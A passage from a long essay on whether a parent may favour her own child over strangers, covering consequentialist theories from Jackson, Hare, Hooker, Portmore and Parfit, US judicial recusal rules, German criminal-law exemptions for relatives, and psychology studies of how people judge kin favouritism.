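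Heydari Fard (2018) explains in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* that, for Jackson, a guide to action must be present to the person's mind. He therefore judges an act by the person's own estimates of what is likely and by desires that rank outcomes as a consequentialist would. The person does not have to calculate, or even want to maximise expected value. If Jill prescribes without reviewing what she knows about the drugs, she can still be acting on that knowledge.

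Jackson explains why a consequentialist would look after her own family by comparing two plans for policing a football crowd. Under one plan, every officer roams and helps whoever needs it, while under the other, each officer watches one sector. The second plan probably works better because the officers get to know their sectors, keep out of one another's way and leave no part of the crowd without cover. Yet nobody who prefers it thinks the people in one sector matter more than those in the next. Similarly, Jackson thinks a person will usually do more good by concentrating on a small group than by trying to help everybody, because she knows what the people in that group need and can help them over many years.

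Crooked Timber (2003) calls this a bold claim about the moral efficiency of everyone looking after their own friends and family. The claim is more plausible for time and attention than for money, since a hundred dollars can do much more for a child in a poor country than for a child who already has enough.

The comparison does not help the mother in the fire. Suppose an officer sees one person in trouble in his own sector and two in the next, and no other officer is near. Any sensible version of the sector plan would send him to the two. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Special Obligations Objection*, describe Robert Goodin's similar idea that special obligations are general duties which society has distributed among particular people. On his view, parents look after their own children because this is a good way to get all children looked after. If some children have nobody to look after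 them, the general duty toward them applies in full again. The two strangers' parents are not at the fire, so on Goodin's view the mother has as much reason to rescue either stranger as her own daughter.

Jackson can justify saving the daughter if the mother's knowledge changes the odds. Suppose she knows the way to her daughter's room and has a 90 per cent chance of rescuing her, but a 40 per cent chance of rescuing each of the two strangers. She can expect to save 0.9 lives by going to her daughter and 0.8 by going to the strangers, so on his view she must go to her daughter. But a babysitter who knew the house equally well would have to do the same, so this result does not depend on her being the girl's mother.

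When the chances are equal, the act is wrong on Jackson's view, which may leave less room for an excuse than Railton's. Heydari Fard takes Jackson to assume that people deserve blame if and only if they act wrongly. A mother who wants her daughter to live more than she wants two other children to live does not rank those outcomes as a consequentialist would. On this reading, her love is part of what is wrong with her motives, so it cannot excuse her.

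### Judging the rules

R. M. Hare, a British utilitarian, distinguished two levels of moral thinking in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the critical level, a person works out which act would be best, as an archangel with "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses" would do. At the intuitive level, people follow principles they learned as children. Hare thought the right principles to teach are those an archangel would choose for people with little time, poor information and a habit of making exceptions for themselves. He thought these would include principles of parental care, because if mothers cared equally for all the world's children, each child would probably be worse looked after.

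Hare's archangel would save the two strangers, but a mother with a good moral upbringing would probably save her daughter. Hare can say that she acted as a good person would, which is close to Railton's excuse. However, Hare's reasons for distrusting calculation are weaker here than usual. People who think they have found an exception to a good principle have often deceived themselves, but this mother knows that saving the strangers would save more lives.

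Hooker's rule consequentialism differs from both because the rules determine which acts are right. On his view, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone in each new generation accepted it. Those results include the burden of teaching the code. If the best code lets a mother save her own child instead of two others, her act is not wrong and needs no excuse.

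The best code would probably allow this, though nobody has measured the harms on each side. Suppose that one parent in a million ever faces such a fire. Under a permissive rule, at most one extra child dies for every million parents. Under a strict rule, that child lives, but teachers and families must bring up a million parents to be ready to leave their own child behind. Weakening all those bonds even very slightly would probably do more harm than one death. Because the fire is so unlikely, parents could perhaps accept the strict rule without it ever affecting how they felt, but then few of them would obey it on the day. Hooker's code would not allow parents to put their own child first if there were a hundred strangers, because it also requires people to prevent disasters, even if they have to break other rules.

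Railton rejects rule consequentialism because an act that fits the best rules may have terrible results when other people do not accept those rules. Hooker's rule about disasters partly answers this objection. But the objection also applies on a smaller scale, since families are secure because millions of parents accept the permissive rule, not because of what this mother does tonight. If she saves the two strangers, families elsewhere will be just as secure, and one more child will be alive. Someone who wanted only the best results would tell her to break the rule.

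Hooker can answer that his theory does not rest on a commitment to maximise the good. He defends it by arguing that it fits our considered moral judgments better than its rivals do and explains them from an impartial starting point. This reply is consistent, but it makes the theory less consequentialist than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on impartiality groups rule consequentialism with duty-based theories because it tells each person to keep the rules herself, rather than to get as many people as possible to keep them.

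### A separate ranking for each parent

A consequentialist might instead add something to the list of good results. *Crooked Timber* imagines two parents on a shore, each with a child at slight risk of drowning, and suggests there is some reason to favor a world in which each parent rescues their own child, if everything else is equal. Perhaps a parent's rescue of her own child is good in itself, as Railton thinks friendship is.

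This gives the mother no reason to put her own daughter first. David Brink (2001) makes this point about friendship in *Impartiality and Associative Duties*. If friendship is valuable, then so is the friendship between two strangers, and I have no more reason to help my friend than to help either of them. Suppose the mother at the fire can either rescue her daughter or hold a ladder so that two other mothers can each rescue their own. If what matters is that mothers rescue their own children, she should hold the ladder.

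Brink thinks associative duties, such as a parent's duty to her own child, trouble consequentialists in a way that other objections do not. Some critics complain that consequentialism permits killing one person to save several, and others that it leaves people no freedom to pursue their own projects. But associative duties both restrict a person and apply to her because of her particular relationships. He argues that these duties are hard for consequentialist theories to account for and have a philosophical rationale at least as plausible as anything consequentialists can offer.

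Agent-relative consequentialists reply that people need not all rank outcomes in the same order. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued in the early 1980s that the value of an outcome can depend on the position of the person assessing it. In one of his examples, Othello has reason to judge a world in which he has killed Desdemona as worse than other people need to judge it. Likewise, a mother can rank her daughter's survival above that of two strangers, while a postman ranks them the other way round. Each then does what has the best results by their own ranking.

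Michael Smith describes a parent, Bloggs, who can give $100 either to his child or to a stranger who would gain slightly more from it. Bloggs believes the consequences are otherwise the same, so nobody can defend the gift to the child by its effect on the family or on Bloggs's character. But if Bloggs may count his own child's gain a little more when he ranks outcomes, the gift to the child has the best results by his ranking.

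In the fire, the daughter's life outweighs the lives of two strangers if the mother gives it more than twice the usual weight. This weight is the multiplier from the calculation about Godwin's palace. Because the mother must choose the outcome she ranks highest, a weight above two makes saving her daughter a duty. A father who gave his daughter the same weight but saved the two strangers would be acting wrongly. If the weight is below two, the mother must save the strangers, and she is free to choose only if it is exactly two.

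Someone who thinks the mother is free to choose in a wider range of cases needs more than one ranking of outcomes. In *Commonsense Consequentialism* (2011), Douglas Portmore uses two, one based on a person's moral reasons and the other on all her reasons. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both. If the mother has more moral reason to want the two strangers to live, but more reason overall to want her daughter to live, she may save either the strangers or her daughter.

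The same device can be used to forbid harm. In *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, Portmore considers rules against committing a certain kind of act even to prevent several other people from committing it. He argues that an act-consequentialist can make better sense of such rules than someone who treats them as absolute limits on the pursuit of good results. A mother could therefore rank the outcome in which she locks strangers in a burning corridor far below the one in which she runs past them. This avoids the difficulty that Kagan raised for Scheffler, whose first formula was based only on how much people lose.

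Letting rankings take almost any shape has a drawback, since a theorist can then reproduce nearly any moral view in consequentialist form. The mother is permitted to save her daughter because of the weight her ranking gives the girl, not because of the principle that people should bring about the best results. An agent-relative consequentialist still has to explain why being the girl's mother justifies that weight, which is the question Scheffler and Kolodny were trying to answer.

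### When both parents favour their own

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that partiality can be self-defeating. Suppose you and I each have one child, and each child is about to suffer a harm of 13. Each of us can either spare our own child a harm of 5 or spare the other's child a harm of 8. We cannot communicate, and we must choose at the same time. The table shows how much harm each child is spared.

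| | You help your own child | You help my child |
|---|---|---|
| **I help my own child** | Mine 5, yours 5 | Mine 13, yours 0 |
| **I help your child** | Mine 0, yours 13 | Mine 8, yours 8 |

Whatever you do, my child does better by 5 if I help her. The same is true for you and your child. So if morality tells each of us to do what is best for our own child, and we both obey, each child is spared 5 when she could have been spared 8. We have both succeeded in following the theory, but we have achieved its aim less well than if we had both ignored it. Parfit calls such a theory directly collectively self-defeating. Smith's worry is different, because there the harm comes from people trying to follow consequentialism.

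A mildly partial parent avoids this trouble. If I count a harm to my child w times as heavily as a harm to yours, I help my own child only if 5w is greater than 8, which means w is above 1.6. Lange's friend, who counts 2.5 times as much as a stranger, would be over that limit. Scheffler's prerogative does not require either parent to help their own child, and leaves both free to do what is better for the two children together.

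Defenders of stronger partiality have several replies. Parfit mentions one, which is to prohibit partiality only when cooperation would be better for everyone and each person expects enough of the others to cooperate. Chappell and Meissner say that this exception may seem ad hoc if partiality is a basic part of morality, but makes sense if partiality is justified only by its benefits. A partialist can answer that the exception serves what she cares about, since her child gets 8 instead of 5. This accurately describes what both parents gain from cooperating, but it doesn't explain why either parent individually should cooperate. If I am sure that you will help my child, concern for my child still gives me a reason to help her as well.

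The partialist therefore needs a moral reason that does not come from her love for her child, and she usually has one. Almost everyone who believes in special obligations believes in other obligations too. If the parents can talk, they can promise to help each other's children, and most partialists think a parent should not break such a promise to gain 5 for her own child. If they can't talk, each parent can still see that it would be unfair to count on the other's restraint while showing none herself. This seems to me enough to solve the problem for a moderate partialist, but not for someone who thinks a parent must always do whatever is best for her child.

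A bolder reply is that a moral theory guides each person's actions without guaranteeing how well everyone will do together. Chappell and Meissner think that morality should resolve conflicts between people from a point of view that nobody can dismiss as biased, and that partialists can tell two conflicting parents only that the stronger should win. That overstates the problem, because a partialist can still forbid the parents to fight, cheat or steal. But she has to accept that two good parents may be trying to defeat each other without either making a mistake.

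Parfit's structure could also arise in a fire. Suppose two mothers are in a burning corridor, each nearer to the other's daughter. Each has a 50 per cent chance of saving her own child or an 80 per cent chance of saving the other's. If both go for the nearer child, each girl has an 80 per cent chance of being saved. Most people would probably want the mothers to do that, and would not think that either loved her daughter any less. In the fire with two strangers, though, nobody else is choosing. If the mother leaves her daughter, nobody will try to save the girl in return, so Parfit's argument gives the mother no reason to leave her.

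### Wrong, but not to blame

Chappell and Meissner defend the standard utilitarian verdict with a harder case, in which a parent must choose between saving her own child and saving five others. They say that the right act is to save the five, but that the right attitude is to love one's child and even to feel a special obligation to her, which will naturally incline the parent toward the wrong act. Parfit calls such an act blameless wrongdoing. Chappell and Meissner add that a utilitarian who let his child die would scandalise people, and the backlash could lead to worse results in the long run.

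They also question whether the intuition in favour of partiality is reliable, since evolution and social pressure would have led people to favour their relatives whether or not morality gave them reason to. Chappell and Meissner add that preferences for compatriots over foreigners, or for humans over animals, can look arbitrary on reflection. But a parent's concern for her child usually does not. Evolution also explains why we think pain is bad, so the origin of a belief does not by itself show that the belief is false.

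Chappell and Meissner also argue that limits on partiality are arbitrary. Nearly every partialist accepts that a parent may not save her child instead of a billion others, so there must be some number at which she has to stop. Chappell and Meissner ask why the limit should be that number and not one higher or lower. They conclude that the only ways to avoid an arbitrary line are to save one's own child no matter how many others could be saved instead, or to count everyone equally, and that the first is untenable. A partialist can reply that utilitarians face similar questions. Hardly anyone can say how many hours of headache are as bad as a broken leg, but a utilitarian needs some such rate to add up results. And not knowing exactly how much extra weight a parent may give her child doesn't show that she should count everyone equally, just as not knowing exactly how much heavier a whale is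 than a horse doesn't show that they weigh the same.

In a 2014 post on his blog, Philosophy, et cetera, Chappell treats utilitarianism as an account of what we have most reason to do, not of minimal decency. On this view, a mother who saves her daughter instead of two strangers falls short of the best act, but she need not fall below the standard we can expect of decent people. This gives her something closer to ordinary permission than Railton does. Chappell allows that the objection about loved ones may justify a move to agent-relative consequentialism, but he doubts that this would make a huge difference in practice.

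The entries below apply each position to the mother who saves her daughter instead of two strangers, when every child has the same chance.

| Position | Her act | The mother herself |
|---|---|---|
| Railton | Wrong | Excusable if her devotion is part of the best character she could have |
| Jackson | Wrong | Blameworthy, on Heydari Fard's reading |
| Hare | Not what an archangel would choose | Excusable, since she followed good principles |
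| Hooker | Permissible, if the best code allows it | Needs no excuse |
| Agent-relative, weight above 2 | Required | Needs no excuse |
| Portmore's two rankings | Permissible, if she has more reason overall to want her daughter to live | Needs no excuse |
| Chappell's blog | Not the best act, but perhaps decent | Needs little excuse |

Whether the mother had permission to save her own child or only an excuse affects what she can say to the parents of the two strangers. If she had only an excuse, she has to agree when they tell her that she ought to have saved their children, although they may forgive her. If she had permission, she can grieve with them and still deny that she did anything wrong.

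An excuse also depends on the parent's motive. Suppose a father saves his daughter instead of two strangers because he wants to avoid an awkward conversation with his wife. Railton's excuse does not cover him, because he did not act from admirable devotion. Hooker's rule permits him to save her, so he does nothing wrong, though his motive may be poor.

The difference is greatest before the fire, when a mother might ask a friend what she should do in such a case. The friend cannot advise her to do something wrong, even if she would be blameless for doing it. If Railton is right, the friend can tell her only that saving the two would be better, and that he hopes she will go on loving her daughter so much that she probably won't save them.

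## When do office and law forbid, excuse or demand favouring relatives?

Many people who defend the mother in the fire would hesitate if she were a firefighter on shift. John Cottingham, a firm defender of partiality, thinks it wrong for a pope to make his nephew a cardinal, a judge to decide her cousin's case, a civil servant to give a friend a contract, or an admissions officer to reserve a place for her friend's daughter. In a passage that Hooker quotes, Cottingham explains that these people don't own the goods they hand out. They hold them in trust for an institution, so they have no right to give them to favourites.

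On this explanation, the limit depends on whose goods a person gives away. The civil servant may spend his whole salary on his friend, but he may not divert the contract money to his friend or even to a famine charity, though nobody would call the gift to charity favouritism.

The impartiality an office requires may also cover only a particular group. In Hooker's example, the head of the United Nations' food programme must count everyone's interests equally, but a county official must do so only for the people of her county. The county official can therefore put residents ahead of outsiders, as her job requires, but she must not put her brother ahead of other residents.

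The political philosopher Brian Barry complained in 1995 that consequentialism extends "to the whole of conduct" the impartiality that common sense expects only of judges and bureaucrats at work (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on impartiality). An act consequentialist can reply that officials should be impartial because everyone's interests matter equally, and that those interests still matter when the official goes home. Cottingham would say that at home she is using what is hers. But Godwin, who regarded all property as a trust, would deny that anything is hers in that sense, so the two sides also disagree about ownership.

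Barry's comparison is slightly unfair to judges. Under the U.S. Code's *Oaths of justices and judges*, federal judges swear to "do equal right to the poor and to the rich". A judge who awarded Fénelon damages because he would use the money to write a great book would break that oath. Consequentialism therefore asks a mother to work out whose success would do the most good, which we do not expect even of judges.

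### A judge whose son is a party

Under section 455 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, as it stood in February 2026, a federal judge must step aside if her spouse, a relative of either of them within the third degree, or the spouse of such a relative is a party to the case. The same applies if one of these people is a lawyer in the case, is likely to be an important witness, or has an interest that she knows the outcome could substantially affect.

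Lawyers find the degree of a relationship by counting the steps up to the common ancestor and down again. A niece is in the third degree and a first cousin in the fourth, so this rule does not automatically cover Cottingham's judge with the cousin. But a judge must also step aside whenever people might reasonably question her impartiality, and that requirement would probably cover her. The parties can waive that broader ground once the judge has disclosed the facts, but they cannot waive the rule about close relatives. A litigant therefore never has to tell a judge that he does not trust her with her own son's case, which he might find hard to do.

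A judge must withdraw from a close relative's case even if she would be perfectly fair. Lucius Junius Brutus, whom Godwin used as an example, is famous for having his own sons executed, but section 455 would still have barred him from presiding over their trial.

One reason for such a strict rule is that love affects what people believe as well as what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Simon Keller and Sarah Stroud, who argue that good friends give each other the benefit of the doubt and work harder to explain away bad evidence about a friend than about a stranger. A judge who sincerely means to treat her son like anyone else may therefore believe his story when she would have doubted the same story from another defendant. Keller and Stroud think this bias is part of being a good friend. If they are right, a judge would have to be a worse mother to judge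 her son impartially, and stepping aside avoids this.

Disqualifying a judge depends on having another judge who can hear the case. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the US federal courts, covers the exception in its guide to section 455. Under the old "rule of necessity", a judge with a disqualifying interest may hear a case if no other judge could, as when the case concerns the pay of every federal judge.

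### Hiding a brother from the police

Under section 258 of the German *Criminal Code* (1998), anyone who knowingly obstructs the punishment of an offender faces up to five years in prison or a fine. Subsection 6 exempts a person who does this to benefit a relative. As of July 2025, Austria had a similar exemption (JUSLINE, *§ 299 StGB Begünstigung*).

Under the German exemption, a sister who hides her brother can be guilty of an unlawful act and still go unpunished. Hefendehl's (2018) lecture slides for law students, *Vorlesung Strafrecht Besonderer Teil*, place the exemption after the questions of whether the act was unlawful and whether the person was guilty. This fits Wolf's view of the mother with a guilty son better than the view that loyalty can make hiding him right.

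Exempting relatives from punishment is also easier to justify because this offence usually has no individual victim. Heinrich (2025), in *Strafvereitelung, § 258 StGB*, classes it as an offence against the public's interest in the administration of justice. When a sister hides her brother, the public loses a conviction, and a legislature can decide to accept that loss. In Wolf's example, however, an innocent man goes to prison, and sparing the mother a penalty does not address his complaint.

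The exemption does not apply to officials who are involved in the case. A detective who hides his brother from an investigation he is working on faces six months to five years in prison, or a lighter penalty in less serious cases. He may love his brother as much as anyone does, but he has also used the state's powers to obstruct its investigation.

The American and German rules cover different relatives:

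| Person | Must a US federal judge leave this person's case? | Is a German who hides this person exempt from punishment? |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter | Yes | Yes |
| Niece | Yes | No |
| First cousin | Only if people might reasonably question her impartiality | No |
| Former husband | Only if people might reasonably question her impartiality | Yes |
| Close friend | Only if people might reasonably question her impartiality | No |

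Neither list is a good guide to how much people owe one another, since a woman may owe far more to her closest friend than to a husband she divorced twenty years ago. But courts can check a marriage or a birth in a register, while almost any accomplice could claim to be a close friend.

### The parent on the bank

Suppose a girl is drowning in a shallow pond while her father and a stranger watch from the bank. Either could easily pull her out. Under section 13 of the German *Criminal Code*, a person who fails to prevent a death is liable for it only if he was legally responsible for ensuring that it did not happen. Parents are the standard example, so the father could be guilty of homicide. The stranger would be guilty of a much less serious offence, because German law also requires everyone to give reasonable help in an emergency. England and most American states impose no such general duty,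 so the stranger would usually commit no crime there, but the father could still be guilty of homicide.

German law also punishes parents more heavily for abandoning a child. Anyone who leaves a helpless person in his care in danger of death or serious injury faces three months to five years in prison. The range is one to ten years if the victim is his own child or someone entrusted to him "for education or care", so a teacher who abandons a pupil on a school trip faces the same range as a parent.

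If a father's daughter and another child are drowning and he can reach only one, he cannot have a duty to save both. The difference in penalties suggests that his duty to his daughter is stricter, which fits the common-sense view better than Scheffler's view that he is merely permitted to favour her. But the law is weak evidence about morality, because Robert Goodin, who thinks that parents' duties are general duties shared out by society, could support the same penalties.

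### Helping a daughter and harming a stranger

A father's duty to help his daughter does not entitle him to use any means he likes. Suppose a pharmacy has one dose left of a drug that his daughter and another child both need to survive. Most people would think he may buy it for his daughter, even if he knows about the other child. If the other child's mother has already bought it, he may not snatch it from her, although in both cases his daughter would live and the other child would die.

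A promise works in the same way. If I promise you a bicycle, I owe you one, but I have no right to take my neighbour's, because my neighbour took no part in the promise and gave up nothing when I made it. Similarly, a father's special obligation comes from his relationship with his daughter. The mother with the drug is outside that relationship, so the obligation cannot cancel what he owes the mother, including leaving her and her property alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article, the philosopher Paul Hurley thinks that each person has a claim against everyone else not to be interfered with.

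Such claims would help explain the limit in Scheffler's no-harm prerogative. If the mother runs past a stranger, he is no worse off than if she had never been there, but if she locks him in the burning corridor, she takes away a chance of escape he already had.

Rights can give way in an emergency, but usually not because of a family tie. A mother may smash a neighbour's fence to reach a child in a burning house, whether the child is hers or a stranger's. Section 34 of the *Criminal Code*, which does not mention relatives, makes such an act lawful if the interest she protects substantially outweighs the one she damages.

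Section 35, which concerns guilt, does mention relatives. A person who commits an unlawful act acts without guilt if it was the only way to save herself, a relative or someone else close to her from danger to life, limb or liberty. Suppose that on a sinking ship, a mother pulls the last life jacket off a stranger and puts it on her daughter, and the stranger drowns. Her act is unlawful because one life does not substantially outweigh another, but section 35 may excuse it and so protect her from punishment. While she is pulling at the jacket, the stranger may fight back, because self-defence is lawful against any unlawful attack, and an unrelated passenger may help him.

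Special obligations can override what we owe to others when little is at stake. A woman may cancel lunch with a colleague to look after her feverish son, although she probably should not cancel it to look after a feverish child she has never met. Overriding someone's claim not to be killed or robbed would need a much stronger defence.

### The firefighter's daughter

Suppose a firefighter on duty reaches two burning rooms, each with a nine-year-old inside, and recognises one of the children as his daughter. He can save only one. If a colleague is with him, he can step aside, as the judge does, and let the colleague choose the room. If he is alone, both children would die if he stepped aside, so he is like the judge whom nobody can replace.

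Cottingham's point about trust gives the firefighter some reason to be impartial, since the ladder and breathing apparatus belong to the fire service, though the courage and the risk are his own. A better reason is that fire services keep other rescuers out. The other child's mother may be standing behind a cordon because a firefighter told her that his crew would go in. If the father then runs to his own daughter, he takes advantage of that mother's restraint. A father who ran in from the street would have kept nobody out. An act consequentialist sees little difference between the two men, except in how their choices might affect public trust, and Barry's complaint is most persuasive here.

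But impartiality does not always tell the firefighter what to do. If his daughter is in one room and five strangers are in the other, most people would say that an impartial rescuer must save the five. The philosopher John Taurek denied that different people's losses add up to a larger total, and thought that a lifeguard who must choose between one swimmer and five could show equal respect by tossing a coin. On his view, an impartial firefighter could give his daughter an even chance against the five. A fire service therefore needs a rule for such cases, rather than leaving them to each firefighter's views about numbers.

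The firefighter is still a father, and his daughter can still expect him to come. He may well feel for the rest of his life that neither choice was right, because either would have wronged somebody, but he still has to pick a room. If his training favours one room, perhaps because it is nearer or has more people in it, he should go there, because he took the job knowing that other parents would rely on him. If nothing favours either room, it is much harder to say that he must not choose his daughter. The civil servant with two equally good bids should not give the contract to his friend, but he has time to draw lots and the firefighter does not.

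Many people would forgive a firefighter who broke the rule for his daughter. The German excuse in section 35 does not cover people who must accept the danger because of a "special legal relationship", and firefighters are a usual example. That exception makes sense when a firefighter shoves someone aside to save himself, but it is less clear that his job obliges him to accept a danger to his daughter, who never agreed to it.

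A triage nurse decides which patients need treatment most urgently. If her son arrives after a road accident, fear may lead her to overrate his injuries, or she may underrate them to prove that she is fair. A colleague can usually take over the decision within a minute, so she should hand it over. She should stay on the ward, though, because the other patients still need her. If she is alone, she has to follow the ordinary order of urgency, even if that means treating another child while her son waits. Hospitals can make it rarer for nurses to face this decision by settling in advance who takes over when a nurse's relative comes in, so that a frightened parent does not have to ask.

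## How do people judge someone who favours a relative?

Philosophers who write about rescues often appeal to what most people would think of a mother who saves her own child. Psychologists have studied such opinions by asking people what they would do themselves, what they think is right, and what they think of somebody who has already made the choice. One person's answers can conflict. For example, a man might say that he would hide his brother from the police, that hiding him would be wrong, and that he would think less of a neighbour who did the same.

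### A cousin down the hall

*What We Owe to Family* (McManus et al., 2020) examined how people judge someone who helps a relative or a stranger. In one story, John helps a new tenant down the hall carry her furniture. She is either a stranger or a cousin he has not seen or spoken to in years. In other versions, both women are moving in, and John helps one instead of the other. In Study 1, 209 Americans each read eight stories of this kind and rated the helper as a person, from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good).

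When only one person needed help, people who helped a stranger were rated 6.27 on average, and people who helped a relative were rated 6.07. When a stranger and a relative both needed help, people who chose the relative were rated higher (5.35) than people who chose the stranger (4.91). Ratings of trustworthiness followed the same pattern. The higher ratings for choosing the relative appeared in all five studies. The higher ratings for helping a stranger when only one person needed help were a weaker effect, which emerged in the last three studies only when the researchers pooled their results.

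McManus et al. suggest that people might have judged Peter Singer the same way if he had kept giving to strangers instead of paying for his mother's care. Helping strangers seems admirable by itself, but people might have condemned him for neglecting her.

The relatives in these stories were mostly cousins or more distant kin, and were never in touch with the person being judged, because McManus and his colleagues wanted to know whether kinship matters apart from friendship or gratitude for past favours. A sister or daughter would presumably affect these judgments more.

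The stakes were also low, since John was only choosing which sofa to carry. Two earlier papers, Hughes (2017) and Everett et al. (2018), come closer to Godwin's question. According to *From Moral Psychology to Methods Morale* (McManus, 2023), participants in those studies thought less of someone who helped a larger number of strangers than of someone who helped one family member. But the relatives in those stories could have had years of shared history with the helper, so the results do not separate kinship from closeness.

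Participants who preferred the loyal helper did not condemn the other one, whose average rating of 4.91 was above 4, the point labelled "neither bad nor good". In Study 4, on a scale from 1 to 9, helpers who chose the stranger averaged 5.80. People who helped neither their relative nor anyone else, as when John stays in his apartment playing video games, averaged 4.28.

### Does obligation explain the ratings?

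Participants in Studies 4 and 5 also rated whether the helper had violated or fulfilled an obligation. In the ordinary stories, they thought helping a relative fulfilled an obligation more than helping a stranger did, whether or not somebody else needed help too. McManus et al. think this belief can explain both halves of the pattern. If John owes his cousin help, he only does what he should by giving it, whereas helping a stranger earns him extra credit. But when both women need help, helping the stranger means letting his cousin down.

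But participants did not think that John owed his cousin very much. In the ordinary stories of Study 5, helpers who chose the stranger averaged exactly 4 on the seven-point obligation scale, which meant that they had neither violated nor fulfilled an obligation. This looks more like a permission to favour one's cousin than a duty. The average is hard to interpret, however, because a participant who thought that John had let down his cousin but done right by the stranger might also have chosen the midpoint.

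McManus later criticised the question himself. Participants answered it after learning what the helper had done, so their opinion of the helper may have affected their view of what he owed. In a new experiment, 611 people rated the strength of the helper's obligation from 0 to 100 before learning whom he helped. In one group, when only one person needed help, they rated the obligation 28 for a stranger and 45 for an out-of-touch sibling. When both needed help, a helper who chose the stranger scored 59 for moral character and one who chose the sibling scored 69.

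If obligation drives these judgments, people who see a bigger gap in what the helper owes should also see a bigger gap in character. The two gaps were modestly correlated when the helper had to choose whom to help (.18 to .39 across the three groups, where 1 is a perfect match), but not when only one person needed help. The results therefore give some support to the idea that people think less of someone who neglects an obligation, but very little to the idea that they think more of someone who goes beyond one.

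McManus then counted the participants who showed both halves of the pattern, rating the stranger's helper higher when one person needed help and lower when two did. Someone who gave both of John's good deeds a 6 would not count, and neither would someone who always rated the stranger's helper higher. Across six datasets, the pattern held on average, but only 6 to 31 per cent of participants showed it.

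### The professor's cousin

In Study 5, 388 people read either ordinary stories or stories in which the helper had a role that called for impartiality. In one of the stories with an impartial role, two students email Debbie, a professor, to ask for a meeting about graduate school on their day off. One is a stranger, and the other is the daughter of Debbie's cousin. The table gives the average ratings of moral goodness, from 1 to 7.

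| What the helper did | Ordinary stories | Role calling for impartiality |
|---|---|---|
| Helped a stranger, the only one in need | 6.22 | 6.05 |
| Helped a relative, the only one in need | 6.05 | 5.75 |
| Helped a stranger instead of a relative | 4.56 | 4.65 |
| Helped a relative instead of a stranger | 5.33 | 4.30 |
| Did not help a stranger | 3.81 | 3.32 |
| Did not help a relative | 3.34 | 3.33 |

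People's preference reversed when the helper had a role like Debbie's, as one would expect from Cottingham's view of office. Most of the change was in how they judged helpers who chose the relative, whom they rated a whole point lower when the helper had such a role. Helpers who chose the stranger got nearly the same rating in both kinds of story. People seem to have withheld the credit they usually give for family loyalty, without giving much extra credit for fairness.

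The obligation ratings also reversed, so participants apparently thought Debbie owed something to her students that John did not owe to his neighbours. Yet 4.30 is slightly above the middle of the scale, so they did not think badly of Debbie for meeting her cousin's daughter. They might have been harsher if she had been awarding a scholarship.

### Would you report your brother?

Lee and Holyoak (2019), in *But he's my brother*, asked people about their own conduct. In their first experiment, 169 Americans imagined coming upon a possible crime, such as a drunk man lying hurt in an alley after an argument with a man in a red cap. It was unclear whether the man in the cap had attacked the drunk man or defended himself. Some participants learned that the man in the cap was a stranger, and others that he was their brother.

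Participants believed more strongly that a stranger had committed the crime than that a brother had, although the evidence was identical (4.19 against 2.83 on average, on a scale from 1 to 6). They also thought the brother's behaviour less unethical and were much less willing to report him to a nearby policeman (2.57 against 4.41 for the stranger). This fits Keller and Stroud's claim that people explain away evidence against those they are close to. It also supports the rule that keeps a judge out of her son's case even if she sincerely means to be fair.

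In the second experiment, with 327 people, participants now judged the crime just as unethical when their brother committed it as when a stranger did. This was true even if they had already said whether they would report him, so they were not excusing the crime to justify their answer. But they were still less willing to report their brother than a stranger (3.44 versus 4.93). A third experiment, with 341 people, replicated both results.

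A more serious crime also made the decision harder when the culprit was a brother, but not when he was a stranger. Participants seem to have felt both loyalty to the brother and a duty to the law, like the mother in Wolf's example whose son has committed a crime.

Lee and Holyoak asked participants how wrong the crime was and whether they would report it, but not whether it would be wrong to keep quiet. A participant who thought she ought to protect her brother would have given the same answers as one who thought she ought to turn him in but knew she would not. The first regards loyalty as a moral reason. The second may agree with Wolf that love can give a person reason to do what morality forbids, or may simply be admitting to weakness.

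### Relatives on the tracks

Most studies of life-and-death choices in this field use the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Bleske-Rechek, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *Evolution and the Trolley Problem*, asked 652 people at an American farmers' market whether they would flip the switch. Each person read only one version, so nobody could see that the researchers were varying the participant's relationship to the person on the side track.

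When the one person was a stranger, 77 per cent said they would flip the switch. The figure fell to 52 per cent for a cousin, great-uncle or great-aunt, 47 per cent for relatives such as a grandparent or half-sibling, and 34 per cent for a parent, child or sibling. Age also mattered. Averaged over strangers and relatives, 34 per cent would sacrifice a two-year-old, compared with 56 to 62 per cent for the older ages. A survey about the burning house would therefore need to keep both children the same age, because otherwise concern for the younger child might look like partiality.

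These percentages do not carry over directly to the fire, because a mother who runs to her daughter's room lets the strangers die, whereas flipping the switch kills the person on the side track. Nearly a quarter of participants said they would not flip it even if that person were a stranger. The effect of the relationship is the drop in the share who said they would kill one person to save five, from 77 per cent for a stranger to 34 per cent for a parent, child or sibling.

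In a second study, of 956 students, the person on the side track was sometimes the participant's romantic partner. Between 73 and 80 per cent would pull the lever if the person was somebody else of about their own age. Half of the single students would pull it if the person was an imagined partner, but only a quarter of the students in relationships would if it was their own partner. This difference fits Keller's individuals view better than the evolutionary explanation given by Bleske-Rechek and colleagues, because only the students in relationships had a particular person to think of. The evolutionary explanation is that people are reluctant because a partner offers a chance of having children, but an imagined partner offers that too.

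People can say they would do something without having to do it. McManus describes a 2007 experiment by Madsen and colleagues that tested what people would endure for their relatives. Participants held a painful squat against a wall, and the longer they lasted, the more money they earned for a relative. They held out longer for a parent or sibling than for a grandparent or cousin. The experiment shows that the preference persists despite some real discomfort, though nobody had to leave a stranger in danger.

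### When all six are brothers

In *Hamilton vs. Kant*, Kurzban, DeScioli and Fein (2012) asked 1,290 people across a set of studies whether they would kill one person to save five, when the six were all strangers, all friends or all brothers. The researchers were testing the idea that the rule against killing is a rough guide that evolved to protect the people we care about. If so, people should follow it most strictly with their brothers. Instead, participants were more willing to kill one brother to save five brothers than one stranger to save five strangers.

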